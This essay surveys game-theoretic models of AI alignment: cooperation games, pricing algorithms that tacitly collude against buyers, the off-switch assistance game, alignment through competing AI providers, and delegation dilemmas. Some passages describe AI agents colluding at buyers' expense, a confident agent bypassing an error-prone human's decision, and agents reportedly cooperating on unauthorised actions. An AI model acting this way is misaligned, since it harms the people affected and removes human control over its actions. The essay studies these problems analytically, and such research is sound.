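Suppose two people's scheduling assistants play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperating means sharing the owner's calendar, and the payoffs are measured only in hours saved. If each owner minds the loss of privacy as much as losing 2.5 hours, mutual cooperation is worth −0.5 to each of them instead of 2. A proof that the assistants learn to cooperate would then show that they leave both owners worse off than if neither had shared a calendar.

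The agent may also influence what people value. Han and colleagues point out that the recommendations people see shape their later interests. Suppose a reader values a news article at 2 and a gossip article at 1, but after a month of gossip values the news at 1 and the gossip at 3. A system that recommends only gossip does badly by the first set of payoffs and well by the second, which it helped produce. A game with fixed payoffs cannot determine which set should count.

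### Sellers who cooperate at buyers' expense

Pricing algorithms are the clearest example of what happens when some of the people affected are not players. In a hypothetical market, two sellers of the same product each have a unit cost of 3 and can charge either 6 or 9. Of 100 buyers, 60 would pay up to 10 and 40 would pay up to 7. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

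| Prices | Profit of each seller | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 6 | 150 and 150 | 280 | 580 |
| Only the first charges 6 | 300 and 0 | 280 | 580 |
| Both charge 9 | 180 and 180 | 60 | 420 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 9 is cooperation. Two tit-for-tat sellers can keep the price at 9 if they interact repeatedly and give the next round's profit a weight of at least 0.8. At that price, the sellers together earn 60 more than they would at a price of 6, while the buyers lose 220, partly because 40 people no longer buy. The outcome is good by any criterion that includes only the sellers, but mutual defection is better when the buyers are included too.

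The mathematics that supports cooperation in a donation game also supports a cartel. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simulated market learn to charge more than the competitive price. After a rival undercut them, the algorithms cut their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. Nobody had programmed this response, and the algorithms could not communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found high prices among pricing agents built on language models, and harmless-looking phrases in the instructions affected how high the prices were.

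High prices can arise even without punishment. Suppose one buyer will pay up to 10, production costs nothing, and sellers choose whole-number prices. Ordinary competition brings the price down to 1 or 2. Now suppose one seller charges 5 or 10 with equal probability, whatever its rival does, and the rival is a low-regret learner. The learner earns 4.5 per round by charging 9, which sells half the time, and only 4 by charging 4, which always sells, so it learns to charge 9. The buyer pays 7 on average, and the first seller earns 2.5, more than it would under competition. In 2024, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved more generally that if one seller uses any low-regret algorithm and the other then roughly maximises its own profit, prices end up close to monopoly levels.

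This example also weakens a possible remedy. A regulator could ban algorithms that retaliate against price cuts, but neither seller here retaliates.

AI agents can also cooperate against the wishes of the people who run them. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes a case in which agents cooperated on actions nobody had authorised. The AI evaluation organisation METR reported on the case in August 2026.

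### Why an agent cooperates

An agent can cooperate without caring about its partner. Suppose it values each unit of its partner's payoff at w units of its own, where w is 0 for a purely selfish agent and 1 for one that treats both players equally. Against a tit-for-tat partner in a long donation game, the agent cooperates at every w from 0 to 1. In a single round, where cooperating means giving up c so that the partner gains b, it cooperates only if wb exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, that requires a w above one third. Observing the agent against tit-for-tat therefore doesn't reveal w, however long the observation lasts, even though w determines what the agent does once a partner can no longer retaliate.

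An agent's owner may have different aims from the agent. In Hintze and Adami's simulations, for example, players set their agents to contribute while they held back. A cooperative outcome may also be unfair, since an extortioner can steer a learner into full cooperation and keep most of the gain. Any claim that an outcome is desirable therefore needs a stated criterion.

Researchers can learn more about why an agent cooperates by varying the situation. If it keeps cooperating when its partner cannot retaliate, when the game is about to end, and when defection would go unnoticed, selfishness becomes a poor explanation. The agent may still be cooperating out of fixed habit. To distinguish habit from concern for people, researchers would have to change what helps people, for instance by making the usual cooperative move harmful, and see whether the agent changes its behavior to match.

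### Agents that are uncertain what people want

Some theoretical work proves results about alignment directly instead of inferring alignment from cooperation. One example is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a human and an AI agent receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it, so the agent has to learn the human's goals from what the human does.

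The best-known result concerns an off switch. An agent is considering an action worth U to the human, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so proposing it yields max(U, 0) on average, which is at least as much as the agent can expect from acting at once or switching itself off.

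Suppose an action is worth +6 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Proposing the action to the human first is worth 3.6, because the human blocks it when it would be worth −8. So the agent gains by letting the human keep control of the off switch, even though no rule requires it to.

The agent's incentive to propose an action to the human, rather than act at once, depends on the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, proposing is worth 3.6 − 6.8e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 47%. If the agent is 95% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 5.3 and proposing is worth 5.7 − 6.1e, so the agent bypasses a human who errs more than 6.6% of the time. The theorem offers no protection if the agent is confident for bad reasons, so the agent's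 initial beliefs must give some probability to what the human really wants.

The model also assumes that the agent's payoff is the human's payoff, which is what developers find hardest to achieve. It usually includes only one human, so it leaves out the agent's effects on other people. If one of the two sellers above had a perfect assistant, it would help that seller keep the price at 9.

### Alignment through competition

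*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, people could get the benefits of an aligned model even if nobody knows how to build one. They would do this by using several models that are misaligned in different ways.

In the model, a user, Alice, must choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several AI providers have information about the state, and each cares about what Alice does. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond, much as a company fixes a model's weights at release. Alice sees these rules, talks to the models and then acts.

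The main condition concerns how the providers' aims surround the user's. Write u for Alice's payoff and Uᵢ for provider i's payoff, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant k, such that for every action and every state

|Σ wᵢUᵢ + k − u| ≤ ε.

Up to a constant shift, Alice's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the providers' payoff functions, even if no single provider's function is close to hers.

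Their motivating example is a doctor who consults models with ties to drug companies. To put numbers on it, suppose there are two drugs, X and Y, and half of the patients need each. Each company's model strongly prefers its own drug:

| Prescription | Doctor | Company X's model | Company Y's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, to a patient who needs X | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| X, to a patient who needs Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
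| Y, to a patient who needs Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Y, to a patient who needs X | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

In every row, the average of the two models' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff, so ε = 0. The companies' biases cancel because when one company gains a prescription, the other loses it.

If X's model is the only one available, it recommends X to everyone. A doctor with no other information may as well follow it, and gets 0.5 on average. X's model gets 0.9, and Y's company, which has no model, gets 0.1. Now suppose Y's company releases a model too, and the doctor tests both and uses only the better one. Y's model can get chosen by giving accurate advice. The doctor and Y's model then each get 0.6, compared with the 0.1 Y's company got without a model.

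The proof for this version of the game generalises the example:

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor gets less than the 0.6 that a perfectly aligned model would give her.
2. Either company could then switch to accurate advice, and the doctor would choose its model.
3. Each company would get 0.6 from switching. In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so each must already be getting at least 0.6.
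4. The average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff, so she must also be getting at least 0.6, which contradicts the first step.

If the weighted average matches Alice's payoff only to within ε, then in every Nash equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because the approximation error affects both payoffs being compared.

Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults all the models, if an aligned model could teach her which action is best. They also show that the condition on the providers' aims is not enough if the providers ignore one another. In the example, X's model would then always recommend X and Y's would always recommend Y, so the doctor would learn nothing.

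A third theorem covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly but sometimes picks an inferior action, though better actions are more likely. Its conclusion is much weaker in practice because it assumes that her information and the models' information partly overlap, and it requires extremely long conversations. With two actions, a rationality parameter of 6.9 and a 1% allowance for conversations that fail to reach agreement, the formula limits her loss to 0.24 plus 2ε only after about 3 × 10²³ rounds. Fewer rounds may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that.

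### When the providers' aims surround the user's

The buyers in the pricing example lack this protection. Both sellers gain when the price rises from 6 to 9, so every weighted average of their profits rises while the buyers' gain falls. If ε is zero, the condition rules out any outcome that all the providers prefer and the user likes less, so it excludes collusion against the user by assumption. In the doctor's case, the companies have no reason to collude, because their combined payoff is highest when every patient gets the right drug.

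Real providers may share some interests. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that AI companies profit when people use their models, and so have a reason to make the models seem trustworthy even where this doesn't help the user. If every provider wants people to use its models more than is good for them, no weighting of the providers' interests removes that bias, and adding another provider with the same bias doesn't help.

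Independent errors are easier to cancel. Collina and colleagues show that if each provider's objective differs from the user's payoff only by independent random error, the average across enough providers comes close to that payoff. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 independent models to reduce the gap, ε, to 0.1 with 95% probability, and the user could still lose 0.2. Few markets have 415 developers, and models trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors.

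Whether ε is small enough also depends on the payoffs at stake. Accurate advice raises the doctor's payoff from 0.5 to 0.6, so an ε of 0.05 is enough to make the guarantee no better than having no advice.

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models come closer to a person's judgements than any one model does. They produced 100 artificial evaluators by rephrasing a prompt, then looked for the best weighted combination. Its mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single evaluator's on ethical scenarios, and 71% to 75% lower on film ratings. Simple averaging did worse than the best single evaluator on film ratings, so the weights matter. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than the best single model did.

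These tests support the general idea more than the theorem's condition. In the ethical scenarios, the "human" was a language model. All the tests measured average error, but the theorem's condition limits the largest error. If a mixture is exactly right in 99% of cases and off by 0.5 in the rest, its mean squared error is 0.0025, but ε is 0.5. The condition is somewhat easier to meet than this suggests, because the proof needs the approximation to hold only for outcomes that occur in equilibrium or under an aligned model's advice.

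They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the bound, and in most cases adding a second provider raised it significantly. Most of the payoff combinations were artificial, and nobody has tested whether real companies settle into such an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria are hard to compute, that real users may not draw the right conclusions from the models' answers, and that a single user, Alice, represents users who want different things.

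### How much communication agreement takes

If people do want different things, an aligned agent has to learn what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyzes how long this takes when the agents are capable and willing to work with us. In its framework, N agents, some of them human, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, they agree to within ε on every objective.

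Collina and colleagues use a bound on how many rounds two parties need to agree about a single decision. If both honestly report their beliefs about two actions, 12,000 rounds are always enough for them to agree to within 0.1 with 95% probability. But *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the later version of Nayebi's paper, proves that once there are enough objectives or agents, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the overhead of reaching agreement.

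A simpler calculation shows why more computing power doesn't help an agent learn people's values. Suppose a person's values consist of 1,000 unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent needs each one to within 0.01. It has to distinguish at least 50 possibilities per number, which takes 5.6 bits. The person must therefore supply about 5,600 bits, or answer 5,600 yes-or-no questions, however clever the agent is. A million people with unrelated values would have to supply 5.6 billion bits.

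Human values are related to one another, and people share many of them, so an agent could predict most of the answers from a few. The lower bound is a worst case and doesn't apply to values with that much structure. How serious the barrier is depends largely on how much structure human values have, which is an empirical question.

Collina and colleagues classify Nayebi's protocols as cooperative because every participant reports its true beliefs. The protocols therefore don't cover an agent that gains by misleading people. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two parties can settle on a belief that is less accurate than the one they would have reached by sharing everything they knew.

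### Delegation that is sensible for each person

A group can also end up worse off even if each person's AI does exactly what that person asks. Hila models this with users who either check an AI's output or accept it by default.

Feedback can lead a single user to stop checking. Hila's users change strategy in response to their trust in the model, the errors they notice and the effort of checking. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a user who checks half of its answers finds errors in 5% of all answers. If the user's trust grows and they check only a tenth, they find errors in 1%. The model seems to have improved, although its error rate hasn't changed.

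Across a population, Hila treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Checking takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people, who can rely on what they read. As more users delegate, those who still check fall behind on speed, and the population can lock into a state where errors spread and people lose the ability to judge quality. Hila writes the payoff from delegating, when n people do it, as

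P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort, and r the advantage of doing what others do. Quality falls as n grows.

This formula produces a dilemma only if delegation also harms the people who check. Suppose instead that the payoff from checking is constant however many others delegate. If everyone delegates and nobody wants to switch, the payoff from delegating must be at least that constant, so nobody is worse off than if everyone had checked. For an example of a dilemma, let s be the share of users who delegate, and suppose the payoff is 3 − 2s from delegating and 2 − 2s from checking. Both payoffs fall as s rises because errors get into the sources that everyone uses. Delegating is always better by 1, yet everyone gets 1 if all delegate and 2 if all check.

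Hila describes harms of this kind but offers no theorem, simulation or data to show that they are large enough. The paper shows that lock-in is possible under assumed payoffs. It also describes better outcomes, such as a lasting minority of careful users, or institutions that require people to disclose where their results came from. In the numerical example, an institution that audits 10% of the work would need a penalty of more than 10 to make checking worthwhile.

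Whether people delegate in this way is still an open question. Han and colleagues ask whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, and when mixed populations stay vigilant instead of rewarding persuasive but unfounded output. They propose experiments in which people and AI agents interact repeatedly.

### The case for and against such models

The best argument for these models is that their assumptions are explicit enough to be proven wrong, whereas a general statement that an AI system "shares our values" is much harder to test. Researchers could measure how often people wrongly allow or block an agent's action and compare that rate with the threshold in the off-switch game. An auditor could refute the exact version of the competition condition by finding just one change that every provider prefers and the user dislikes. For Hila's dilemma, researchers would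 need to measure how much one person's unchecked work harms everyone else.

In these models, adding a provider with the same bias as the others does not help Alice, but adding one with the opposite bias may, even if it is no better aligned. Training an agent to be more confident can weaken its reason to defer, even if its goals stay the same.

Critics can reply that the proofs assume some alignment in the payoffs, and that creating this alignment is the hard part. The assistance game gives the agent the human's payoff from the start, and the competition theorem assumes that the user's aims already fall within the range of the providers' aims.

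Inferring the payoffs from behaviour would not solve this problem, because any fixed behaviour maximises some payoff, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. An agent that defects on everyone is then perfectly aligned with the payoff inferred from its defections. The claim that an agent serves people's values is meaningful only if someone measures those values separately from what the agent does.

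The objection is more damaging in some cases than in others. In the pricing example, profits and buyers' losses are amounts of money, so an outsider can calculate that a price of 9 costs buyers 220 without knowing anything about the algorithms' goals. Hila's model has no comparable unit for the loss of shared standards of evidence, so someone has to choose a number for that loss, and the model's conclusion depends on the choice.
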